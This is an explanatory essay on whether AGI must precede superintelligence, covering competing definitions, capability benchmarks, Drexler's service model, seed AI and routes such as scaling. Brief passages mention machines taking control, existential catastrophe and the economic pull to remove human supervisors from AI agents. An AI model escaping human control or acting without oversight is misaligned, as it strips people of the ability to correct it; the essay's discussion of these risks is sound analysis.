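# From AGI to Superintelligence: Whether One Must Precede the Other, and Whether the Result Would Be Abundance or Catastrophe

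## What do AGI, superintelligence, takeoff and scarcity mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system, or a collective of them, far more capable than the best humans or human organisations at virtually all cognitive tasks. Several of the largest technology companies now say they are trying to build ASI. Researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists, whether it has to come before ASI, how quickly one could lead to the other, and what would follow. Some expect an end to poverty and even to economic scarcity, while others see a serious chance of human extinction. Part of the disagreement is about words, because people often mean quite different things by "AGI" or "abundance".

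### From Turing to the laboratories

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, in which a person tries to tell a machine's typed answers from a human's. In a lecture the next year, he predicted that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities and said that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

The statistician I. J. Good gave an argument for this prediction in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. His conclusion also depends on a premise missing from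 the passage, that the difficulty of each round of improvement does not grow faster than the machines' intelligence.

I. J. Good thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called it "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* opens with this passage but leaves out the condition, although Yudkowsky has long warned about uncontrolled AI. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge later gave the idea its popular name in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge considered superhuman minds essential to the singularity, and thought technology without them would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

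The term AGI is younger. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) traces it to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, who required a system to rival the human brain in complexity and speed. Good had also expected that builders would need to understand the brain much better. The success of the language models of the 2020s, which learn in ways that are not very human, suggests that nobody needs to copy the brain. Shane Legg, then a young researcher, also suggested the term around 2001, when some colleagues wanted a title for a book. According to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, the group learned of Gubrud only when he turned up in an online discussion years later. Legg later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, now part of Google, and helped write three of the works that this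 vocabulary depends on.

OpenAI made AGI its mission in its 2018 charter. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was beginning to aim beyond AGI, for superintelligence. That summer, Meta named a new division Meta Superintelligence Labs.

### How high is the bar?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This excludes a chess program, which excels in only one domain. The definition doesn't specify how large the margin must be, or whether the comparison is with an average person, a Nobel laureate or a whole university. Later definitions differ mostly in how they settle these two points.

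Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate AI systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. An "Emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person or slightly better. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" means better than every human. A narrow system can reach the Superhuman level, as AlphaFold does in predicting the shapes of proteins. A general system at that level is ASI. The tasks are cognitive and include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. A system doesn't need a robot body or consciousness, and it is rated on what it can do, even if nobody deploys it. Morris and colleagues don't specify what share of the tasks a system must pass, but they expect it to be very high, though less than 100%.

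*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by another group at the same laboratory, places AGI at the median human on most cognitive tasks and treats this as the same thing as "Competent AGI". The two standards differ, greatly so on specialist work, because Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question. On a translation task, that means the median translator, whereas the median human may not speak the language at all.

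For Genewein and colleagues, an ASI must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, and it must be perhaps ten times faster or more. The imagined experts have only the technology of 2010, because better tools would make them more capable, and with unlimited tools they could first build an ASI and then have it do the task.

The forecasting group AI Futures (2025) has largely given up the word AGI in favour of narrower milestones. One is top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another is ASI, whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional. To make "twice" mean something, the group converts ability into standard deviations, the usual statistical unit of distance from the middle of a population:

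$$s_{\text{ASI}} - s_{\text{best}} = 2\,(s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{median}})$$

If the best human at some task is one in a million, that person stands about 4.75 standard deviations above the median, so an ASI would have to stand about 14.25 above it. Fewer than one person in 10<sup>45</sup> would be that talented by chance, which is why AI Futures speaks of sampling from parallel Earths. No one knows whether human talent still follows a bell curve that far out.

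| Source | Term | Whom the system must match or beat | Over what range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | AGI | humans, while working with high autonomy | most economically valuable work |
| Morris and colleagues | AGI ("Competent") | the median adult who has the skill | most cognitive tasks |
| Genewein and colleagues | AGI | the median human | most cognitive tasks |
| Bostrom | ASI | humans, by a wide margin | virtually all domains of interest |
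| Morris and colleagues | ASI | every individual human | a wide range of cognitive tasks |
| AI Futures | ASI | the best human, by twice that person's lead over the median professional | virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Genewein and colleagues | ASI | tens of thousands of coordinated experts with ten years and 2010 technology | virtually all tasks and domains |

The last two rows are hard to rank. Genewein and colleagues allow one ASI to consist of millions of copies working in parallel. A large enough organisation of AI systems, each no better than a top expert, might therefore qualify under their definition even if no single member came close to the AI Futures threshold. Forecasts of when ASI will arrive may refer to different events if they use different definitions.

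### One model, several verdicts

By late 2026 the strongest models can do things that very few people can. According to Genewein and colleagues, models have proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches. The models also work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Their abilities are uneven, and they still fail at some fairly ordinary office work.

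OpenAI released one of these models, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him as describing AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when asked whether this was a formal declaration. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize, the organisation behind one of Astra's most impressive results, made a point of not calling it AGI.

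The scores collected in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would count as AGI really arriving?") (吴, 2026) are compatible with all of this. On ARC-AGI-3, which drops a model into unfamiliar environments without telling it the rules, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, which let the model keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Astra also scored 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 59.3% on complex professional tasks and 41.4% on a test that resembles real office workflows.

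The researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that generality is what matters and that the chatbots of that year were already AGI. By their standard, Astra is AGI too, but AGI existed three years before the announcement. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and Astra's score of 41.4% on office workflows does not show that it does. The company's own definition is therefore among the hardest for Astra to meet. The psychologist Gary Marcus asks for reliability comparable to a human's, and whether Astra qualifies depends on how much failure one tolerates. According to 虎嗅网, Astra can finish tasks of up to 12 hours alone with a 50% success rate, but only up to 70 minutes with an 80% success rate. Marcus also proposed five tests, and *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reports that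 he requires a system to pass only three. Astra cannot pass one of them, cooking in a stranger's kitchen, because it has no hands, but the other four (following a film, following a novel, writing a long bug-free program, and translating proofs into symbolic form) do not require a body.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies the weak point in claims of generality based on test scores. Performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, which is usually chosen by the party making the claim. The paper also gives the best reply, which is that if a system does expert-level work across a wide range of paid jobs, insisting on some further ingredient of generality starts to look like metaphysics. Astra probably meets the standard for generality when compared with a typical person on written tasks with clear answers, but probably not when given a month in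 an ordinary office with vague instructions.

### A score with no mark for "human"

All of these definitions use people as the standard. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define intelligence without that comparison. They start from the informal idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and its environment responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. Always guessing one is best if the coins are fair, and a more intelligent agent notices after a while if they are not.

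The score, usually called the Legg-Hutter score, adds up an agent's results over every environment that a computer program could describe:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is one environment out of the set E, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, which never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one with a ten-bit description counts for 1/1,024 and one with a thirty-bit description for about a billionth. The score is the agent's average success across all describable tasks, with simple tasks counting for more.

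Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because chess is only one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A crude program that records which actions have worked before would score higher, because it does slightly better than chance in nearly every environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer can run, gets the highest score. It considers every possible environment, weighs each by its simplicity and by what has happened so far, and picks the action with the best expected result.

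The formula places agents on a continuum from a random agent to AIXI and does not refer to humans. People, dogs and GPT-6 Astra would each have a score, but the definition contains no step or ceiling at the human score. Genewein and colleagues rely on this when they treat AGI and ASI as regions of one scale. The argument is sound, but it removes only one reason for expecting machines to stall at human level, which is the feeling that this level is special. How hard it is to move up the scale is a separate question, and known brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains.

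The score has serious problems as a test. Nobody can compute K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that building a practical test from the formula is not straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects giving simple environments more weight. This matters because different weights could reverse the ranking of two agents. Genewein and colleagues also acknowledge the obvious complaint that people care about performance in this world, not an average over all computable ones. They say they do not use the score literally, which seems right.

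### Takeoff, effective compute, alignment, catastrophe

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. Its speed is measured by how long that takes, which could be anywhere from months to decades. Dates for a takeoff depend on which milestone marks its start. AI Futures often uses the Automated Coder, which it now defines as an AI good enough at coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Such a system might arrive well before one that matches people at everything else. An intelligence explosion, in current usage, is the acceleration in AI progress that results when AI does AI research. It could cause a fast takeoff, but takeoff could also happen without it.

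Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a laboratory keeps the same chips but finds a training method that needs a third as much computation, its effective compute triples. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending by about 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by about 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year. Each factor is uncertain, and the product is more uncertain than any one of them.

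Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. It is distinct from capability, because a system could understand what people want and still pursue something else. Good's condition that the machine be docile was an early statement of the alignment problem. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count even if everyone survived, while a war that killed a billion people would not if civilisation recovered.

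### Three claims about scarcity

Economists call a thing scarce if, at a price of zero, people would want more of it than there is, so that having it means giving up something else. This is broader than the everyday meaning, which is "rare". Bread is scarce even in a full supermarket, because the flour, the ovens and the baker's time could have been used for something else.

People who predict a world "beyond scarcity" may be making any of three claims. The most modest is that everyone's material needs will be met, meaning enough food, a decent home and medical care. Here, "abundance" means goods cheap enough to make this possible. There can still be prices, wages and plenty of unsatisfied wants.

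A bolder claim is that most goods are nearly free. This doesn't imply the modest claim. If machines made everything except land almost costless, a person with no income and no land could have plenty of goods but nowhere to live. Nearly free also doesn't mean free. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls fourfold every year, a job that costs a billion dollars today will cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand in ten. Even then, somebody would have to decide whether to use the chips for that job or another one.

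The boldest claim is that scarcity itself has ended, meaning there would be as much of everything as people wanted even if it were all free. A single exception refutes this claim, and exceptions are easy to find. For example, a particular hill has room for only so many houses. Positional goods, such as first place in a race or the grandest house in town, are valued for being more or better than what others have, so making more of everything for everybody doesn't make them less scarce.

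## Must AGI come before superintelligence?

The answer depends on whether "before" refers to definitions, timing or causes, and people who disagree about the order are often answering different questions. The evidence suggests that every ASI would also meet the bar for AGI, that there will probably be a period when the world's best AI system is an AGI but not yet an ASI, and that building an ASI probably doesn't require an AGI. These conclusions are in decreasing order of confidence.

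### Squares and rectangles

On most definitions, an ASI is automatically an AGI. Genewein and colleagues define an ASI as an AGI that is superhuman in almost every domain. They therefore don't count AlphaFold or AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, because each is superhuman in only one domain. Bostrom's definition doesn't mention AGI, but the result is the same, because a system that greatly exceeds people at virtually everything must also match the median human at most things.

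The exceptions come from definitions of AGI that require something besides ability. OpenAI's charter, for example, requires high autonomy. A system might answer any question better than a large team of experts but do nothing until someone asks. It would be an ASI for most purposes, but it would not meet the charter's definition of AGI.

None of this settles what happens first. Even if every superintelligence is an AGI by definition, developers might not have to build a less capable AGI first.

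### When the last weak ability catches up

Real AI systems have jagged abilities, far above human level in some tasks and below it in others. If AGI means at least human level at every cognitive task, then it arrives when the weakest ability reaches that level. The strong abilities will have kept improving in the meantime, so the first AGI will be far beyond people at many things. Genewein and colleagues make the same prediction because today's models are already superhuman in many respects but not general enough to be AGI.

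To see how large the effect can be, suppose an AI system has five abilities that start between one-eighth and 32 times human level, and all of them double every year.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/8 | 1/2 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| After 1 year | 1/4 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| After 2 years | 1/2 | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 |
| After 3 years | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |

The weakest ability needs three doublings to equal a human:

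$$T_{\text{AGI}} = \log_2 \frac{1}{1/8} = 3 \text{ years}$$

The strongest ability is always 256 times the weakest, so when the weakest reaches human level, the strongest is at 256 times human level. Faster progress across the board would bring that date forward without changing the ratio.

People sometimes conclude from this kind of example that there will be no AGI stage at all, and that the first system to count as an AGI will already be an ASI. The example does not show that. An ASI has to be far beyond people at virtually everything, including the things it used to be bad at. If "far beyond" means *k* times human level, the weakest ability has further to go:

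$$T_{\text{ASI}} - T_{\text{AGI}} = \log_2 k \text{ years}$$

With *k* = 8, that is another three years. The AGI stage is skipped only if the last weak ability jumps from below human level to far above it between one system and the next. This could happen, since companies have a strong incentive to work hardest on whatever is holding their systems back.

The gap between AGI and ASI also depends on how many abilities must reach human level. For AGI, Genewein and colleagues require human level only on *most* cognitive tasks. Three of the five abilities in the table start above human level, so by that standard the system is an AGI in year zero, six years before it becomes an ASI. If AGI required human level on every ability, the same data would give a gap of three years.

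The numbers in the table are neater than real measurements would be. "256 times human level" makes sense for reading speed, but its meaning is unclear for proving theorems. Other tasks have a ceiling on accuracy. No system can count the cups on a table more accurately than a person who counts them correctly, so "far beyond" human level on such tasks can only mean faster, cheaper or more reliable.

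An AI that matched human experts, but did not exceed them, across a broad range of tasks would fit neither label well. Genewein and colleagues point out that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, since no human is an expert at everything, and they place it between AGI and ASI. Even an AGI that only matched the median person on each task would have some advantages over that person. It could read several books in seconds, and its owners could copy it along with everything it had learned.

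### Proofs and coffee mugs

The AI results of 2026 are a good test of how jagged the profile is. The top end includes much more than the Navier–Stokes result. Genewein and colleagues mention a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, add the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They also ask whether models can reliably do things that people find easy. In one question, models must look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, they must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

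The team at Google wrote questions that would be embarrassing for a top model to get wrong. Each starting question had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and at least one of five leading models had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. The team then wrote variants of each question by changing names, reordering clauses or altering the picture. Four people who had not seen a question before tried it with pen and paper, and the team dropped the whole family of variants unless at least three of the four people got it right. After a further check for ambiguity, 136 families of four questions remained, for a total of 544.

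Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models on the test and collected six answers to every question. They report ordinary accuracy on a single try, and also a much harsher score, the chance that a model gets a whole family right on four tries at each of its four questions, or 16 correct answers out of 16. If a model gives *c* correct answers out of six to a question, the chance that four of them picked at random are all correct is a ratio of two counts, and the score multiplies this over the family:

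$$\text{family score} = \prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

If a model gets one of its 24 answers for a family wrong, its score for that family falls from 1 to 5/15, or a third.

| Model | Single try | All 16 correct | All 16, maths and algorithms | All 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
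| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, usually by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting. Longer reasoning doesn't help much with these errors. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its 16-out-of-16 score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and algorithms, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Models consistently show the same weakness on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 image questions that people find easy.

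People showed the opposite pattern. On the full pool of candidate questions, they did worst on maths and algorithms, at 76%, and best on vision, at 84%. The models averaged 98% on maths and algorithms and 83% on vision. The two groups answered different sets of questions, so only the ordering is comparable. The reversal also appears across 19 finer categories, where human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. People were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

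So the profile is jagged, but the top models still look roughly human at these easy tasks, which were chosen to expose their weaknesses. A single person got 90.8% of the surviving starting questions right, and 12 of the 18 models beat that on a single try. Nobody asked the people to answer 16 times in a row. If they had an independent 90.8% chance each time, they would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time, which is worse than every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. That calculation surely underestimates people, who tend to keep getting a question right once they understand it. The selection of questions also affects both sides of the comparison, since Kelly and colleagues kept questions that earlier models had failed and that most of their human testers had passed.

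That suggests a different ability is holding back a strict AGI today. *Humanity's First Exam* consists of single questions, with no tools or long projects. Office workflows, where GPT-6 Astra scores 41.4%, are a better candidate for the weakest column in the table.

Weak abilities can also improve quickly once companies notice them. Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 answers right on 30.5% of the vision families, and its successor, Fable 5.2, did so on 62.4%. A similar improvement in the last remaining weakness would make the AGI stage short. No system is an ASI yet, but several arguably meet the "most tasks" bar for AGI, and if they do, the AGI stage has already begun.

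### A superintelligence made of services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that older writing on superintelligence gets the likely order of events wrong. That writing usually imagines one general mind that gets smarter by rewriting itself. Drexler saw that companies were making separate AI products for separate jobs, such as translation or image recognition, and asked what would happen if they kept doing so. He called the result Comprehensive AI Services.

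Rohin Shah's 2019 summary, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes a service as an AI system with a limited job and limited time and resources to do it. Translation is Drexler's main example. A superhuman translator would need to know a huge amount about history, engineering and psychology, but it would use this knowledge only to translate a text and then stop, with no longer-term plans. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) compares this with how people built machines to exceed the body's physical abilities. A human body can run, lift and fight, but people built cars, cranes and guns as separate machines, each far better than the body at its one job.

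A collection of narrow products would normally leave some tasks that no product covers. Drexler answers that making a new service is itself a task, so AI can do that too. A client describes what they want, and different services interpret the request, ask about anything unclear, propose a design, build and test it, then monitor the finished product and collect complaints. With enough of these services, the collection can take on any task by first producing a service for it.

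Drexler argues that if AI can gradually speed up all human tasks, then it can gradually speed up all of AI research, since the parts that people still do are human tasks. Anyone who doubts that AI can speed up every human task can also doubt the conclusion. But the argument doesn't require any system to modify itself. Research services find better algorithms and training methods, engineers or other services use these to build better research services, and the improvement happens across the industry. Drexler thinks a general agent that transforms itself would be strictly harder to build, and so would not be on the shortest path.

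If Drexler is right, people could have superintelligence without ever building a general *agent*. The collection as a whole would still be general, because it could do any task, and Drexler himself equates general intelligence with the ability to develop new capabilities in general. His model therefore leaves the point about definitions intact, but it does bear on causes, since nobody would need to build a single human-level artificial person before going further.

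### The pull towards agents

Drexler's critics mostly accept that services come early. Their doubt is whether the arrangement would last.

Shah thinks the history of deep learning counts against Drexler's proposal. In image recognition and then in language, a single network trained on the whole task beat systems that people had assembled from parts. He expects services first, because structured approaches need less computing power, and then a unified AGI that outperforms them at most tasks. Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), points out that to write his essay he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He doesn't see how anyone would divide that work between an idea-understanding service and an essay-writing service. People also use the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so if many services need those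 faculties, it would be more efficient to build them once. Ngo sees a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, and weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

Alexander worries about tasks with few past examples to learn from, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack. For these, people rely on common sense, which they seem to have because they know a little about thousands of subjects. Drexler agrees that such tasks may require broad knowledge and learning while working, but he says a system with those abilities can still be a service. This makes the disagreement hard to pin down, because if a service can know everything, learn anything and plan a war, "service" mainly means that the system stops when the job is finished.

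The computer engineer Wei Dai, commenting under Shah's summary, asked why somebody wouldn't assemble an AGI from services as soon as that became possible. Shah replied on Drexler's behalf that an AGI wouldn't be able to do much that the services couldn't, and that existing training methods produce systems with limited time horizons. Wei Dai doubted that there would be much of a delay. Agents can now finish longer tasks, which has weakened Shah's point about time horizons.

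Then there is money. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that AI which only gives advice will lose out to AI which acts. Part of the argument is Amdahl's law, a rule about how much anyone can gain by speeding up one part of a process. If a human takes up a share *h* of the total time, then even infinitely fast AI in all the other steps gives

$$\text{speed-up} \le \frac{1}{h}$$

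If a human supervisor accounts for half of a trading firm's delay, a faster AI can at most double the firm's speed. The better the AI gets, the more the firm loses by keeping the supervisor. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Gwern writes that by about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

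Gwern also claims that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run and how long to think. He offers a short proof that agents are never worse, because an agent can always decline to act and so serve as a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when to hold back, which can't be taken for granted. Gwern may also overstate how much agency adds, since language models get much of their ability from learning to predict a fixed body of text, which involves no action. The economic argument for agents is harder to rebut, because most people who ask how to do a task would rather have it done for them.

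In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, Drexler revisited his report. He thought the abstract model had held up well, but conceded that he had imagined specialised systems for specialised jobs, whereas one general technology could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. This badly weakened his argument that general agents would be more complicated to build than services, although he didn't think it was fatal. He now thought general agents were easier to develop than he had expected, and likely to appear. He still thought they weren't worth the risk, and said he knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unified agent is more valuable than a well-organised set of task-focused ones. He added that a general model is easy to adapt to a narrow role.

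The agents of late 2026 fit about half of Drexler's description. A company can have one copy of a model write code, another test it and another review it, each with a limited job and a budget. But the same general model does all three jobs, and some of the jobs, though bounded, have become very large, such as moving a 500,000-line program into another language. Events have also happened in a different order from the one he expected. Companies built general systems while many of the individual services were still worse than a competent professional.

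### A seed AI

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, but his argument for an intelligence explosion relies only on its ability to design machines. By that argument, a system that excelled at AI research but was hopeless at law and poetry could also start an explosion. Yudkowsky used the term "seed AI" for a system that is good enough at improving AI to start this process but isn't yet superintelligent, and perhaps isn't even generally intelligent.

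AI research seems to suit a jagged profile fairly well. Much of it consists of programming, mathematics and running experiments, and the results are often numerical, so a system can tell whether a change was an improvement. Models are strong at this work, and the abilities they lack, such as reading a cluttered photograph, hardly matter for it. In 2019, Drexler could already cite automated searches that had found better network designs and training rules than people had written. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that models are already helping modestly by producing and selecting training data for their successors.

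In the example with five abilities, suppose AI research needs only B, C, D and E. The system then reaches human level at research after one year. Suppose also that this halves the doubling time from then on. The weakest ability now reaches human level after two years instead of three, and eight times human level after three and a half years instead of six. AGI still comes before ASI, but the faster progress doesn't depend on reaching AGI first, and the gap between them shrinks from three years to one and a half.

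It is doubtful that research can do without the abilities in which models are weak. Researchers have to decide which of many possible experiments should get computing power, interpret ambiguous results, and pursue a vague idea for months. These skills look a lot like the ones models lack in office work. Drexler expected fundamental innovations and the choice of where to search to depend on human insight for some time. If research taste turns out to require a broad understanding of the world, a seed AI would already have to be close to an AGI.

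A middle way, roughly the current one, is for human researchers to supply the judgement while AI does the rest. Together they can keep improving AI, however quickly or slowly, without first building a system that has the full range of human abilities. This is the main reason to think AGI isn't causally necessary for superintelligence, but it isn't proof, because nobody has yet built superintelligence by any route.

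### Skipping the milestone

Some researchers think AGI is the wrong goal. One is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which he co-wrote, objects to the word "general". It argues that humans aren't general, and only seem so to themselves because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, for example, may be the greatest chess player in history, but he is bad at chess by any standard except the human one, because a program that beats him is not particularly hard to write.

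They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is best for every possible problem. A method does better than others when it suits the problems it is used on, so they expect a system that predicts how proteins fold to do it better if it doesn't also have to fold laundry. They propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns.

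Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already replied to an earlier version of the claim about humans. They said it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of these, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both statements can be true. But the theorem covers all conceivable problems, and the ones people care about share a lot of structure, so it supports the argument less than it seems to. The language models that now do research mathematics also translate and write code. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a broad system may do well by specialising internally, which makes their prediction hard to test.

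Their proposal doesn't really offer a way around AGI either. A system that had adapted to exceed humans at every human task would meet nearly every definition of AGI. They have changed the goal and how progress is measured, but reaching the new goal might still involve building AGI along the way.

Ilya Sutskever has come closest to planning to skip the AGI stage. A co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, he left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion and has no product. When the Dwarkesh Podcast asked him in November 2025 whether the plan was still to go straight for superintelligence, he said "Maybe." The attraction is that a company with nothing to sell can avoid market competition and the compromises that come with it. He gave two reasons he might change his mind. The work could take longer than he hopes, and people may need to see powerful AI in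 use because essays about it don't convey what it is like. He said he now puts more weight on releasing AI in stages than he used to.

Sutskever is critical of the term AGI, which he says caught on as a reaction to "narrow" AI that could only play chess or checkers. He argues that a human being isn't an AGI by the standard the term suggests, because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and makes up for it by continuing to learn. The superintelligence he has in mind is like a brilliant and eager 15-year-old who knows very little. Its owners would deploy it as a programmer or a doctor, and it would learn the job by trial and error. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, added that copies in different jobs could pool what they learned, so that one model could eventually do all of them.

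It is hard to say when a system like this would become an AGI. On its first day it would know too little to match the median adult at most skilled tasks, so by a test of present performance it wouldn't be an AGI, let alone an ASI. If its copies then learned every profession within a few months, it could meet both standards in quick succession. This seems the most realistic way for the AGI stage to shrink to almost nothing, although it depends on a learning method that Sutskever declined to describe.

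"Straight to superintelligence" also partly describes what a company releases. Sutskever said that even under such a plan he would release the system gradually, and that the question was what to release first. A laboratory might work on an AGI privately for a year and release nothing until the system was well past human level. Everyone else would then go from having no AGI to having an ASI in a day.

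## By what routes could AI go far beyond human level?

Human expertise takes decades to acquire, passes slowly from one person to another, and is lost when the expert dies. Software doesn't have these limits, which is the main reason to doubt that AI would stop improving near human level.

Suppose a laboratory has an AI system exactly as good at research as one competent scientist. The laboratory can copy the system along with its knowledge, pause it for a year, move it to a faster computer or give it more working memory. Copies can also merge what they learn, because training a neural network consists of many small numerical corrections, and identical copies can average the corrections from their separate experiences. Two scientists have to explain things to each other in words. Genewein and colleagues point out that all these advantages grow with computing power. But they add that sharing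 experience has limits, because an agent that only sees recordings of another's actions can misjudge which actions caused which results.

The brain doesn't seem to be the limit on learning either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates very roughly that language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person uses by adulthood. If that is even close, learning methods much better than today's are physically possible, because the brain already uses one.

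Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI: more compute and data, new algorithms, collectives of many AGIs, and AI that improves AI. Developers can follow all four at once, and progress on one helps with the others.

### More compute and data

The first route is to continue what has worked so far, which is training larger networks on more data. As developers have done this, the networks' prediction errors have fallen along fairly smooth curves called scaling laws. *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, puts the growth in computing power for the largest language-model training runs at five times a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000 times in total. Increases of this size have mattered a lot in the past. GPT-2 wrote grammatical text that meant very little, while GPT-4, which came out about four years later, could answer questions about law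 and science. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that GPT-4 took between 100,000 and a million times as much effective compute as GPT-2.

The main uncertainty is how much further scaling would improve AI. Scaling laws predict a model's errors on data like its training data, but nobody has an equally good law for useful abilities. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, while the world's computing power has multiplied. This could mean diminishing returns, but the index has no natural unit, so a point gained today may reflect a larger improvement than a point gained two years ago. Brute force also has limits. The best chess programs examine only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations, and they win because they choose well which ones to examine. Letting a current model reason for longer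 helps, but Genewein and colleagues say the gains level off fairly soon.

Even if individual systems stopped improving, more effective compute would allow more copies to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, based on annual growth factors of 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms. At that rate, for every copy of a fixed system that can run today, 1,000 could run in three years and 10 billion could run in ten years, which is more than the number of people alive.

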